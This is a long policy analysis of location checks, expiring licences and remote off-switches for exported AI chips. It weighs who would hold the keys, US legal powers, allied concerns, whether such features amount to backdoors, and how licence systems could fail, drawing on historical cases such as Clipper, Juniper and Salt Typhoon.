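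BIS's rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to address this gap. According to Holland & Knight, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, other D:5 countries or Macau. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

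An exporter must find out how the data centre checks its customers, and if its operator can't or won't say, the law presumes that the exporter knew about any violation. The rule also covers customers from other countries who train models on a Chinese company's behalf, and it adds up the capacity of linked data centres so that an operator can't split the work between them to avoid the rule. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, is exempt if someone files a report.

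The rule also covers some chips that are already abroad. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, an operator may need a licence if it starts using them to supply a lot of computing power to a Chinese company. The House has also passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce require licences for the remote access itself.

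Enforcement will depend mostly on customer records, which have the same weakness as chip export paperwork. A Chinese company could hide behind a front company, or rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. Training a single model across ten sites would be slow and awkward, but the 7,000 chips would still be useful for smaller jobs. The rule may also increase demand for smuggled chips by making rented ones harder to get, so BIS probably needs both the rule and a way to find missing chips.

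### What an off-switch would add

American agents can't seize a smuggled chip in Shenzhen even if a location check exposes it, and selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal within China, as Epoch notes. The lead might help them stop the next shipment or prosecute someone outside China. According to the joint statement on Megaspeed, 17 defendants had been charged in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

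A usage licence, which runs out even if the chip never contacts anyone, would reduce what buyers would pay for a smuggled chip. The servers in the Super Micro case work out at about $31,000 per chip, and Epoch says resale prices can be up to twice the original, or about $62,000. If a chip that would normally last five years stopped after 30 days, a buyer would get about one-sixtieth of the use, worth roughly $1,000. Smuggling would then be profitable only if someone could unlock the chips cheaply and in large numbers.

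Neither feature would do much about chips already in China. Their owners have no reason to install an update that reports the chips' location or disables them, so the 660,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch's estimate would mostly stay in use until they wore out or became obsolete. The features would mainly affect later shipments, and their benefit would grow as the older chips became outdated.

Licences could also limit access to rented chips. The chip can't detect who is renting it, but the key holder could refuse to renew the licences of a data centre that sold too much computing to Chinese companies. That would affect chips the data centre had already bought, whereas blocking its next export licence would only stop it from getting more.

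## Who would hold the keys, and what could they do with them?

A data centre whose chips need regular renewals depends on the key holder, who signs them, for as long as it uses the chips. A working system also needs someone to vouch for each chip, write its firmware, run the landmark servers and keep the list of which chip belongs where. One company or government could do several of these jobs.

### The chain of control

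The chain starts with the chip designer's root key, the secret key behind the certificates that identify genuine chips. If Nvidia withdrew the certificate of the H100 in Johor, a landmark would reject its replies, but the chip would keep working.

Whoever signs a chip's firmware, normally its designer, could use an update to make a chip that only reports its location require a licence to run. The owner could refuse to install the update, unless the chip stops working without regular updates. The designer also decides whether owners can get around its firmware. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Foster says Nvidia's public documents mention a debug mode that appears to bypass secure boot. He considers such a mode unacceptable in exported chips, and thinks Nvidia could probably close it with a firmware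 change.

The landmark operator decides whether to accept a chip's replies. Nvidia does this for its own location feature. Foster would instead put the landmark inside the data centre, using a locked-down iPhone wired into the building's network that could check 100,000 GPUs one at a time. A signed reply within 10 microseconds would show that a GPU was no more than about a mile from the phone, and satellites would show where the phone was. The customer would then have a device in its building that someone else controls, and would have to trust Apple as well as Nvidia.

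The last two positions are the keeper of the chip register and the licence signer. Commerce could become the keeper under the Chip Security Act. There is no licence signer yet because no such licences exist.

| Position | Likely holder | What it could learn | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root key | The chip designer | Which keys belong to genuine chips | Other parties' trust in a chip, but not the chip |
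| Firmware signer | The chip designer | Whatever its firmware reports | Anything its firmware can block, once the owner installs it |
| Landmark operator | Nvidia today; CSET would prefer a certified third party | Each chip's distance, network address and times online | Nothing with a plain location check; the chip itself with a geofence |
| Register | Commerce, or the makers and sellers | The owner, user and place of every chip | Nothing directly, though a wrong entry could start an investigation |
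| Licence signer | A regulator or a group of governments | Which chips ask for renewals, and when | Every chip that needs a new licence |

Nvidia currently holds the top three positions for its own chips, so even if a government began signing licences, the company could still issue firmware that ignored them.

The licence signer's power also depends on how much discretion it has. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that a ruleset would normally be the same for every chip, so its author could not easily single anyone out. A licence can target one owner for reasons the chip cannot detect, and this would work equally well against a company that has broken the law and one that has only annoyed the signer.

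A key holder could also restrict a data centre without shutting it down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip may exchange data with. Chips would check the cap periodically and cut their links if a regulator had lowered it. If the cap in Johor fell from 10,000 chips to 8, the company could still run small models for its customers but could no longer train a large one.

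### What US law can demand

American law makes it fairly easy for the government to obtain a company's records or forbid a transaction. The law is much less clear on whether the government can make a company take a new action, such as signing a command that disables a customer's chips.

The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce subpoena records, including location data, in its investigations. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, expects that the government could easily get location data from exporters this way even without a register of its own. Storing the data abroad would not protect it much, because an American company generally has to produce records it controls wherever they are. (The CLOUD Act of 2018 makes this explicit for cloud and communications providers.) Commerce may not need a subpoena for some of the data. CBS News reports that Fleet Intelligence will verify foreign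 cloud companies' chips and their locations for Commerce audits.

The government could also easily stop an American licence signer from renewing. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can impose sanctions. Americans then need permission to provide services to anyone the Treasury Department has listed, and signing a renewal would very probably count as a service. The Commerce Department has its own blacklist, the Entity List, and can also privately order a company to obtain an export licence before supplying particular customers. Commerce's existing rules cover goods, software and technology, so it might have to amend them to cover a renewal message sent on its own.

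A stop command is harder to compel because someone at the company has to sign it. The closest legal test came in February 2016, when a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute from 1789. Apple fought the order, and a judge in New York rejected a similar request. The FBI then dropped the California case after finding another way into the phone, so nobody knows how higher courts would have ruled.

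The government might have a stronger legal basis in the 1977 emergency law, which includes the power to "direct and compel", or in the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of other work. Kellerman thinks the government could plausibly direct firms to disable chips in wartime. That seems right, though any legal dispute would probably come after the chips had been disabled.

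An expiring licence therefore fits existing law much better than a kill switch does, because the government can forbid the next renewal without ordering anyone to attack a customer's machines.

Washington can also press companies less formally. Nvidia needs Commerce's permission for every sale of advanced chips to China, and in August 2025 President Trump said the company had agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 chip sales there in return for licences. No statute sets such a charge. A company in that position might well comply with a request to delay some renewals without asking for its legal basis.

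### Seeing and cutting off

Farrell and Newman (2019) call this kind of power weaponized interdependence. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage over others". In Farrell and Newman's account, global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because each newcomer does best by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. The government with authority over a hub then gains a lever that nobody designed for it.

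Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks created it in the 1970s partly to avoid depending on a system owned by one New York bank. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and nearly all large banks had come to depend on it.

A hub gives a government two separate powers. One is the power to see what passes through the hub, known as the panopticon effect. The US Treasury used it after the attacks of September 2001, when it subpoenaed payment records that SWIFT kept at a data centre in Virginia. The other is the power to cut others off, known as the chokepoint effect. SWIFT cut off Iranian banks in 2012 after the European Union required it.

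To monitor a network or cut others off from it, a government needs jurisdiction over the network's hub and suitable laws and agencies at home. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States, acting with its allies, can do both in financial messaging. On the internet it can see a great deal, but it lacks the domestic institutions to require that other states be cut off.

AI chips do not fit this theory neatly. Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary trade in goods that have many suppliers and need no network. An H100 has few rivals, but it needs no network once sold, so the Johor company could use it for years without contacting Nvidia again. A location check would connect the chip to a hub that can track it, and a licence would connect it to one that can also disable it. The Chip Security Act would put exported chips in roughly the position of the internet, while Foster's licensing bill, if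 the licences expired, would move them closer to that of the banks.

Location data reveals only a limited amount. Kellerman reports that the demonstration located an H100 to within about 500 km. The register matters more, because Washington could consult it before a trade negotiation.

### The argument for concern

Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political, since it would create "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would not accept. The objection depends on five claims:

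1. One government can compel the key holder.
2. Buyers have no good substitute.
3. The feature reaches chips that buyers have already installed.
4. The government would use it for ends other than stopping smuggling.
5. Nothing would stop the government from doing so.

A buyer could worry without being certain of all five claims. If the buyer gave each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 percent. A good objection that cut the chance of the fifth claim to 20 percent would lower the total to about 8 percent.

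### Could one government compel the key holder?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer that the government would not hold anything. CAIS Action Fund says, "Companies—not the government—prove their chips remain in authorized locations." This is weak protection for the location data, because Commerce could subpoena it from an American company. It is a better answer to concerns about remote disabling, because the Act does not require a licence that anyone could withhold.

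Moving the key abroad would only partly protect its holder from American pressure. In November 2018, after Trump had withdrawn from the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, SWIFT again suspended some Iranian banks, although it is based in Belgium and the EU opposed the sanctions. American sanctions can threaten a foreign company's access to dollars and American customers. So the first claim is close to certain for an American licence signer, and fairly likely for a foreign one with business in the United States.

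### Could buyers go elsewhere?

Kellerman puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI chip design between 70 and 95 percent. A buyer who distrusts Nvidia can go to AMD, but AMD is also American. CSIS expects that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could gain customers by offering chips without American compliance features, and "not necessarily because of technical superiority".

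American law might reach even a European chip designer. According to a study by Guillaume Beaumier and Madison Cartwright, quoted by Kellerman, Washington restricted sales of foreign-made chips produced with American software or technology to the Chinese company Huawei in August 2020. Companies in Taiwan and South Korea faced losing access to American software, designs and equipment if they kept supplying Huawei. A French AI chip designed with American software and made in Taiwan would be exposed to the same kind of restriction.

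Washington could stop the French company from making more chips, but it could not switch off the ones already in Johor. A buyer who mainly fears losing installed machines could therefore gain a good deal from a somewhat slower chip with no built-in licence.

Kellerman argues that Washington would lose any coercive power it gained from chip surveillance if China built real alternatives to Nvidia. That may take years, and a five-year supply contract signed today would end before then.

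### What would an off-switch add to an embargo?

The United States can already refuse to sell a country more chips and forbid American companies to support the ones it has. The third claim matters mainly because the new feature would add to these powers, as the following example shows.

Suppose a country has 100,000 chips that each last five years, with their ages evenly spread. Under an embargo, it loses only the chips that wear out, about 20,000 a year. If the chips instead need 30-day licences, as in the earlier example, and the signer stops renewing them, about 3,300 chips stop working every day.

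| Time after the cut-off | Still running under an embargo | Still running if nobody renews the licences |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | about 99,500 | about 66,700 |
| 30 days | about 98,400 | none |
| 6 months | 90,000 | none |
| 1 year | 80,000 | none |
| 5 years | none | none |

In a three-month trade dispute, the country would lose 5 percent of its chips to the embargo. Its government could wait, look for other suppliers and hope Washington changed its mind. If the licence signer withheld renewals instead, the country would have no working chips for the last two months. The signer could also offer to restore every machine within hours of a deal, whereas lifting an embargo would only let the country start ordering chips again.

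The example understates the effect of an embargo on a country that is still adding chips. If the country had been doubling its chips every year, about half of its 100,000 chips would be less than a year old, and only about 3,000 would wear out in the first year of the embargo. But it would also miss its next doubling, leaving it with about 97,000 chips instead of 200,000.

Stopping support would add little to the embargo in the short run. Even with no replacement parts, ordinary hardware failures would put fewer than 500 of the 100,000 chips out of service in a year. The rest would miss security fixes and newer software, which would matter more over time. A fighter jet depends much more on its maker, and halting support might ground a fleet fairly soon. Kellerman cites a *Wired* article in which Farrell and Newman describe the F-35, an American jet that many allies fly, as needing constant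 maintenance, software updates and intelligence data, all of which the US government can block.

The objection is much stronger for customers who rent. An American cloud company can close a foreign customer's account the same day, with no special chip. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments restrict direct sales to small buyers and promote remote access instead, so that chips stay in a few large data centres that governments can track. For customers who rent, a licence inside the chip would give whoever controls the cloud company almost no extra power. The licence would matter most to buyers who had bought their own machines to avoid that dependence.

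November's rule on computing for Chinese companies already applies to some installed chips, but it depends on the operator obeying or Commerce finding out that it hasn't. Refusing a renewal requires no cooperation from anyone in Malaysia.

A location check alone does not change the embargo, so the third claim is true of it only with regard to monitoring.

### Would Washington use it for other ends?

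On 25 August 2025, Trump wrote that countries with taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory against American technology companies would face new tariffs and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips unless they removed those measures. This is the clearest evidence that a president sees chip supplies as leverage in disputes unrelated to smuggling. It was only a threat, though, and it concerned future exports, since he had no way to turn off chips abroad.

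A few months earlier, Washington had done something similar to China. In late May 2025, Commerce sent letters requiring makers of chip-design software, including Synopsys and Cadence, to get licences for sales to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July, after the two governments reached a truce in a trade dispute that also involved China's exports of rare-earth metals. In this case the government gave an actual order, the companies obeyed it, and it lasted about as long as the bargaining. Because China is a rival, the case is weaker evidence of how Washington would treat Malaysia or France.

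The dispute over the International Criminal Court in The Hague is closer to what allied countries fear. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft says that it never suspended its services to the court and was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to his disconnection, so it is disputed who cut off the account. The sanctions forbade Americans to provide Khan with services, which covered email without needing to mention it. A sanctions order could cover chip licences in the same way.

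Other well-known cut-offs were company decisions. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off Starlink, the satellite internet service run by his company SpaceX, near Crimea during a Ukrainian attack in 2022. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that the service had not been on there and Musk had refused to extend it. In July 2025 Reuters reported that, in a separate incident in autumn 2022, Musk ordered a shutdown that disconnected Ukrainian troops during a counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Earlier that year, Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink to press Ukraine for a minerals deal, which Musk denied.

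If even part of this is true, a private company that holds the keys can affect a war without any government order, so buyers have reason to worry about Nvidia's judgement as well as Washington's.

Supporters of off-switches would choose the John Deere case as their example. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian soldiers had stolen farm machinery worth about $5 million from a dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine. Some of it reached Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked it remotely. CNN's source, an unnamed contact of the dealer, also said the thieves seemed to be looking for a way around the lock. As reported, the lock served the rightful owner against thieves, as an anti-smuggling licence is supposed to do. The case also shows that tractors in ordinary use could carry such a lock with few people noticing.

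CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have backed away from F-35 purchases or reconsidered them, partly over concern about American control through embedded software. Cost and a wish for independence also played a part, so it is hard to say how much the software mattered. Kellerman says that the jet has no secret kill switch, and no government has publicly reported that Washington disabled an F-35.

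These cases show Washington using access to technology in disputes over trade and over an international court, which is enough to make the fourth claim likely for export bans and sanctions. None shows a government remotely disabling lawfully owned equipment in a friendly country. Whether a president would switch off an ally's installed machines is much less certain, and no president has had the means to do so with AI chips.

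Some of the intended uses already go beyond stopping smuggling. Foster, the licence's main advocate in Congress, says owners of large groups of chips should have to report every six months what the chips are doing. If Elon Musk decided that he no longer had to report, officials could raise it with him at his next renewal. Foster also wants licence conditions to become the main business of international AI safety conferences. These may be good aims, but they belong to a general regulator of AI, and they would give the licence signer many more reasons to refuse. Huizenga's June draft of the Chip Security Act also lets Commerce vary its mechanisms by region and company according to "foreign policy objectives" as well as the risk of diversion.

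### Would anything stop it?

The best reason to think Washington would hold back is that switching off a customer's chips could ruin the market for American ones. At $31,000 each, the 100,000 chips in the example would be worth about $3.1 billion. Every other foreign buyer would see that its own chips could be disabled the same way. A government that wants the world to build on American technology would lose far more if those buyers turned away than it would gain in one dispute.

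The argument gives good reason to doubt that a government would openly shut down an ally's chips on a large scale. It gives less reason to doubt that a government would threaten to, because a threat does little harm to the government making it if the other side gives in. The argument also assumes that the people who decide would suffer the damage. Much of it would fall on Nvidia and on later administrations, while the president who made the threat could take credit for the concession.

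Nvidia would resist, and it has influence. Eastland reports that in 2025 the company led a lobbying effort that kept the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying AI chips, out of that year's defence bill. But the White House backed that effort, so its success is weak evidence that Nvidia could prevail against the president.

Congress is not much of a check either. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the chip bills in the current defence package, would as introduced require Commerce to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain chip exports, so that Congress could block them. As Kasanmascheff describes the bill, it gives Congress no similar chance to stop a refusal. A Malaysian company that lost its licence would also have few American politicians to speak for it.

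Some foreign governments could retaliate. Foster counts six or eight countries that control essential steps in making AI chips, including the Netherlands, France, Germany, South Korea and Japan. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If Washington shut down Dutch data centres, the Netherlands could threaten to stop supplying or servicing those machines. Malaysia has no comparable leverage, so remote disabling would probably be safest to use against the countries least able to retaliate.

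All of these restraints depend on people noticing. Suppose the licence signer renews 95 percent of a country's chips on time but makes one politically awkward company wait three weeks over a paperwork question. Other buyers might hear about it but not believe the delay was deliberate, since honest delays would also happen. Foster asks "who owns the cryptographic key", and says it is "not okay with the rest of the free world" for Trump alone to decide who keeps running their GPUs. That concern applies at least as much to a quiet delay as to a public shutdown.

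## Is a location check or an off-switch a backdoor?

Nvidia objects to location tracking and off-switches partly because, it says, they would put backdoors in its chips. Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that a location check is not a backdoor. The two sides disagree partly about what "backdoor" means, and security specialists don't use the word consistently either.

### What makes something a backdoor?

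The *backdoor* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US government's standards agency, defines a backdoor as "an undocumented way of gaining access" to a computer system. *Backdoors*, by the computer scientists Thomas and Francillon, makes this more exact by comparing what the developer designed, what the machine does and what its user expects. It defines a backdoor as a deliberate feature that is in both the design and the machine, but that the user does not expect, and that gives access to functions or information the machine is supposed to protect.

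They divide a backdoor into an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. Suppose someone had hidden a stop command in the H100 in Johor. The input source would be the network connection, the trigger would be a particular secret message, the payload would be the code that halts the chip, and the privileged state would be a level of control that only the owner should have.

The forensics specialist Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, considers a mechanism a backdoor only if it works against the purposes disclosed to the owner, runs without the owner's consent, and lets someone undisclosed control it. He does not count compelled consent or consent that the owner cannot withdraw.

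Under all these definitions, a backdoor involves some concealment. But the White House publicly announced the most famous example in this debate, the Clipper chip of the 1990s, and explained what it was for. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* includes a looser definition from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body that Congress set up, which covers any "intentionally designed vulnerability that enables access". A fully documented feature could meet that definition. It is therefore more useful to ask what a feature lets an outsider do, and whether the owner knows about it, agrees to it and can refuse it.

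### Four cases

| Feature | What an outsider can do | Does the owner know? | Does the owner agree? | Can the owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software that the customer installs | Read measurements and estimate the location | Yes | Yes, if it is optional | Yes, unless a law or contract requires it |
| The maker's signed firmware updates | Change anything the firmware controls | That there is an update, but rarely everything in it | To updates in general | Usually, but at the cost of missing security fixes |
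| A documented licence check | Stop the chip by not renewing | Yes | Yes, if the buyer accepted it at purchase | No |
| A hidden command | Whatever its designer intended, including stopping the chip | No | No | Only by luck, for instance if the chip is offline |

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence belongs in the first row. When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, the company called it opt-in and said the customer would manage the data. A year later Nvidia made the same software compulsory for some foreign cloud companies. Those companies must now accept it to buy from Nvidia, so on Zdziarski's view their consent is doubtful. But they know what the software is for and who runs it, so it still isn't a backdoor. Customers can read the code that runs on their own servers, but not the code that runs on Nvidia's.

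Firmware updates are harder to classify because their contents change. Zdziarski discusses a similar case, an update that adds a licensing component the user may not want. The owner can make an informed choice if the maker discloses the change first, but a maker that doesn't has broken the understanding on which the owner accepted updates. Wccftech quotes Nvidia's assurance that no feature in its GPUs lets it or "a remote actor" disable them, but this can only cover the firmware that existed at the time.

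A documented licence check fails Zdziarski's consent test, because the owner can't turn it off, but it passes the other two. It matters a good deal whether the check is there at purchase or added later. A company that buys a licensed chip in 2029 has at least accepted the terms, but the owner of the H100 in Johor bought a chip without a licence, so a check added by a security update would come without the owner's agreement.

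China's regulator suspected in 2025 that Nvidia's chips contain a hidden command. Nobody has publicly shown that they do, but outsiders can't easily rule it out. Thomas and Francillon report that analysts still find the vast majority of real backdoors by laborious manual work, and a bug that someone left in on purpose can look like an accident. A hidden expiry, which disables a chip unless it receives regular signals, would be harder to conceal. As a commenter on Schneier's blog noted, the chip would stop working in any building that blocks those signals.

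### Nvidia's case and the replies

Nvidia makes its fullest argument in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement from August 2025. It begins with GPUs in machines such as CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, where a sudden shutdown could kill someone. Huizenga's draft of the Act covers only data-centre products, which excludes most of those machines. But a hospital may send its scans to a data centre for analysis, so the exclusion doesn't remove the danger.

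Nvidia's main argument is that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers", because anyone who got control of it could disable the chips. A kill switch creates a single point of failure, whereas good security uses several layers so that no one failure brings down the system.

CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, says that it doesn't want kill switches either. It replies that a ping-based check runs separately from the chip's computing, much as temperature monitoring does, and that a chip would work as before even if someone moved it. This is a good answer for location checks, but it doesn't address Nvidia's argument against off-switches. Nvidia had reason to worry about off-switches, because the Senate's 2025 bill told officials to study ways of modifying the functionality of illicitly acquired chips, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington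 non-profit, pointed out.

Petrie's thousands of locks on each chip would remove the single point of failure for physical attacks, but whoever holds the one secret key would still control them all. Nvidia's argument also applies to some degree to its own firmware-signing key, which is already a single point of control over a very large number of chips. The best argument for accepting that key is that updates mostly benefit the owner, who can usually decline them.

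Nvidia also says that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them. It cites Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws made public in 2018 that let programs read data they shouldn't, and says there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor. That is true, but nobody in Congress has proposed a secret one. A stronger objection is that any new code may contain mistakes. CAIS Action Fund answers that location checks would rely on the attestation functions already in the chips and add no new hardware vulnerabilities, though flaws in the software could still be serious. CSIS notes that the bill directs Commerce to avoid exploitable vulnerabilities but doesn't specify how anyone would verify a location if attackers compromised the protected part of the chip.

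On spyware, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that timed pings would reveal nothing about what a customer does with a chip. CAIS Action Fund adds that makers already collect more sensitive readings, such as power use, which can reveal when a company is training a model. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool also collects those readings, so it discloses more than a timed ping would.

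The two sides come closest over smartphones. Nvidia rejects the comparison with "find my phone" because "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". CAIS Action Fund quotes this sentence to support location checks but leaves out the word "optional". The dispute is over whether the check should be optional, since smugglers would decline an optional one. The Act's supporters can still argue that an owner who is legally required to run a check, but could physically remove it, is in a much better position than one whose chip stops working without it.

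Nvidia's last comparison is with a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Some lenders do nearly that. The New York Times reported in 2014 that about two million American cars had devices that let a lender prevent the engine from starting if the borrower missed a payment. The borrowers had agreed to the devices in writing, so these were hardly backdoors, but some borrowers were still left stranded.

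Independent cryptographers have mostly written about access to encrypted messages, not chips. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), fifteen of them, including Matt Blaze and Bruce Schneier, argued that built-in government access makes systems more complex, and therefore more prone to flaws, and that it concentrates valuable keys where attackers will look for them. The argument about keys applies directly to licences, and the one about complexity applies to location checks too, though with much less at stake.

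### The Clipper chip

The National Security Agency (NSA) designed the Clipper chip to encrypt phone calls while letting the police listen with a court order. Each chip had its own permanent secret key. The government split a copy of that key into two parts and gave one to each of two agencies, so that neither could use the key alone. This arrangement is called key escrow.

For each call, the phones agreed on a temporary key. The chip encrypted this key with its own permanent key, added its serial number and a 16-bit checksum (a short number for detecting errors), and sent the bundle along with the call. Police with a warrant could read the serial number, collect both parts of the permanent key, and use it to decrypt the temporary key and then the conversation. To stop users from leaving the bundle out, the receiving chip refused to work unless the checksum was correct.

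In 1994 Blaze, then at AT&T, found that the 16-bit check was too short, because one random bundle in 65,536 passes it. On a card that used the same system, each attempt took about 38 milliseconds, so finding a bundle that passed took 42 minutes on average. That bundle contained no usable key, so the user could use the NSA's strong encryption and the police could not use the bundle to decrypt the messages.

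The flaw Blaze found let users escape the control, as a smuggler would want to do with a licence check. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law wrongly describes it as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor. Modern digital signatures are far too long to guess in this way, so that mistake shouldn't recur. But the NSA's experts missed it and a researcher outside the agency found it, which is a good reason to let outsiders attack any chip lock before it goes on sale.

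CAIS Action Fund is right that a ping-based location check differs from the Clipper chip, because it needs no new hardware and can't read anyone's data. An off-switch based on licences can't read data either, but it concentrates power more than Clipper did, because one signing key could license every AI chip, whereas a thief needed two agencies' records to listen to a Clipper phone.

### Juniper's altered number

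In December 2015 the American network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in the software of its NetScreen firewalls. One change added a secret password that gave an intruder full control. The other was subtler and affected the random numbers the firewalls used to encrypt private connections.

The Dual EC generator keeps a secret internal number, the state, and uses two fixed public values, P and Q. It combines the state with Q to produce an output, and with P to produce the next state. Someone who chose P and Q to have a hidden relationship can work out the next state from an output.

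A toy version with ordinary numbers shows how. Every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. Let Q be 5, and let P be 5 to the 3rd power, which leaves a remainder of 10. If the state is 7, the output is 5 to the 7th power, which leaves 17. The next state is 10 to the 7th power, which leaves 14. An eavesdropper who sees the 17 and knows the hidden 3 can raise 17 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,913 and also leaves 14. The eavesdropper can then predict every later output. With numbers of realistic size, nobody else could find the 3.

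Dual EC was suspect because the NSA had promoted it and cryptographers at Microsoft had shown in 2007 that its two constants, P and Q, could have a hidden relationship that would let anyone who knew it predict the generator's output. Juniper used its own Q. In 2012 intruders replaced that value with their own, which presumably let them decrypt the traffic, and Juniper did not publicly report the change for three years.

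Juniper's case is closely parallel to chip licences. An intruder at the chipmaker could replace the regulator's public key in the licensing firmware with their own before the company signs the next update. Every updated chip would then accept the intruder's commands. Engineers could guard against this by wiring the key into the silicon, as Petrie proposes, or by letting outsiders check each release. Juniper's case is much less relevant to plain location checks, because an intruder who changed the key in one of those could fake a check but could not control the chip's computing.

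### Salt Typhoon

A 1994 law requires American phone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap calls. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had got into systems that companies including Verizon and AT&T used to handle court-ordered wiretap requests. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed in November that the hackers had copied information covered by court-ordered requests, along with many customers' call records and some people's private communications.

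A system built for lawful access had become a target for a foreign government, which learned something about whom the United States was watching. But the hackers also broke into ordinary parts of the networks, and officials haven't said that the wiretap systems were their way in. The intrusions are therefore weaker evidence that lawful access creates a security hole than that it makes an existing one more valuable.

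The nearest equivalent for chips is the register of locations and users, or Nvidia's monitoring servers. A thief could use the stolen data to learn where a country keeps its computing power, but not to turn anything off. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that the exposed locations could include those of chips in American and allied government systems.

### When a location service fails

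Most faults in a location service would make chips look farther away than they are, which proves nothing about where they are. A mislabelled landmark would do more harm. Suppose the operator's records list a Singapore landmark as being in Guangzhou, in southern China. The H100 in Johor would answer it in 3 milliseconds, and the speed-of-light rule would wrongly place the chip within 300 km of Guangzhou.

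Landmarks elsewhere would expose the mistake, because a chip cannot be near both Guangzhou and Kuala Lumpur. Thousands of chips would also appear to move to China on the same day, which should make an official suspect the landmark. But if there were only one landmark and the official were impatient, the company in Johor might lose its next shipment.

A thief with one chip's secret key could frame its owner more precisely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that other chips could then pretend to be that chip. A chip in China, for example, could answer location checks in its place. The owner could lose money and customers because of the accusation. But the real chip would keep working, and the owner could show it to an inspector.

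### When a licence system fails

Licences only add running time, so someone who stole the licence key could unlock smuggled chips but couldn't ordinarily stop a lawful one. Petrie's 2024 firmware design allows an exception, because a chip accepts only licence numbers higher than those it has already used. A thief who also got into a data centre's network could give each chip a licence with the highest possible number and a few seconds of running time, after which it would reject every genuine licence. The version in which the chip generates a new random number for each licence doesn't have this weakness.

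A stolen key for a stop *command* would be far worse, because the thief could halt every online chip where the message wasn't blocked. Hackers have stolen signing keys before. In 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and leaked two of its certificates for signing Windows software, which criminals then used to disguise malware. The certificates had expired, and they were not the keys to Nvidia's GPU firmware. In 2023 hackers leaked start-up signing keys for more than a hundred products from the computer maker MSI. Owners couldn't replace some of those keys because the matching values were permanently fused into the chips.

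Replacing a stolen licence key would also be difficult. If the chip's public key is stored in firmware, every owner has to install an update. If it is built into the silicon, the regulator must either tolerate unlimited forged licences or have the chips replaced. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that flawed security features could mean replacing millions of chips, and calls the record of such features mixed at best. Replacing a million chips would cost $31 billion at the $31,000 per chip implied by the Super Micro case.

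A shutdown could happen by accident, without any theft. In December 2018 an expired certificate in software from the network supplier Ericsson cut off mobile data for up to 32 million users of the British operator O2. In March of that year, another expired certificate had stopped Oculus Rift virtual-reality headsets around the world. The company couldn't send out the repair as a normal software update, because updates needed the same certificate. If a location service's certificate expired, every check would fail but the chips would keep running. If chips needed a valid certificate to accept their licences, they would all start rejecting good licences at the same moment.

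A server failure would cause damage more slowly. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips on 30-day licences, about 10,000 would stop if the licensing office went offline for three days. None would stop if owners could renew ten days early. With one-day licences, all 100,000 would stop by the end of the first day.

Restarts would make an outage worse under Petrie's embedded design. If a storm in Johor cut both the power and the internet connection, the chips would stay off after the electricity came back, until they could get new licences.

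Ordinary updates can cause mass failures too. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Data centres already face that risk and can test an update on a few machines before installing it everywhere, but they have no similar way to test whether an outside office will still respond next month.

### Which features earn the name

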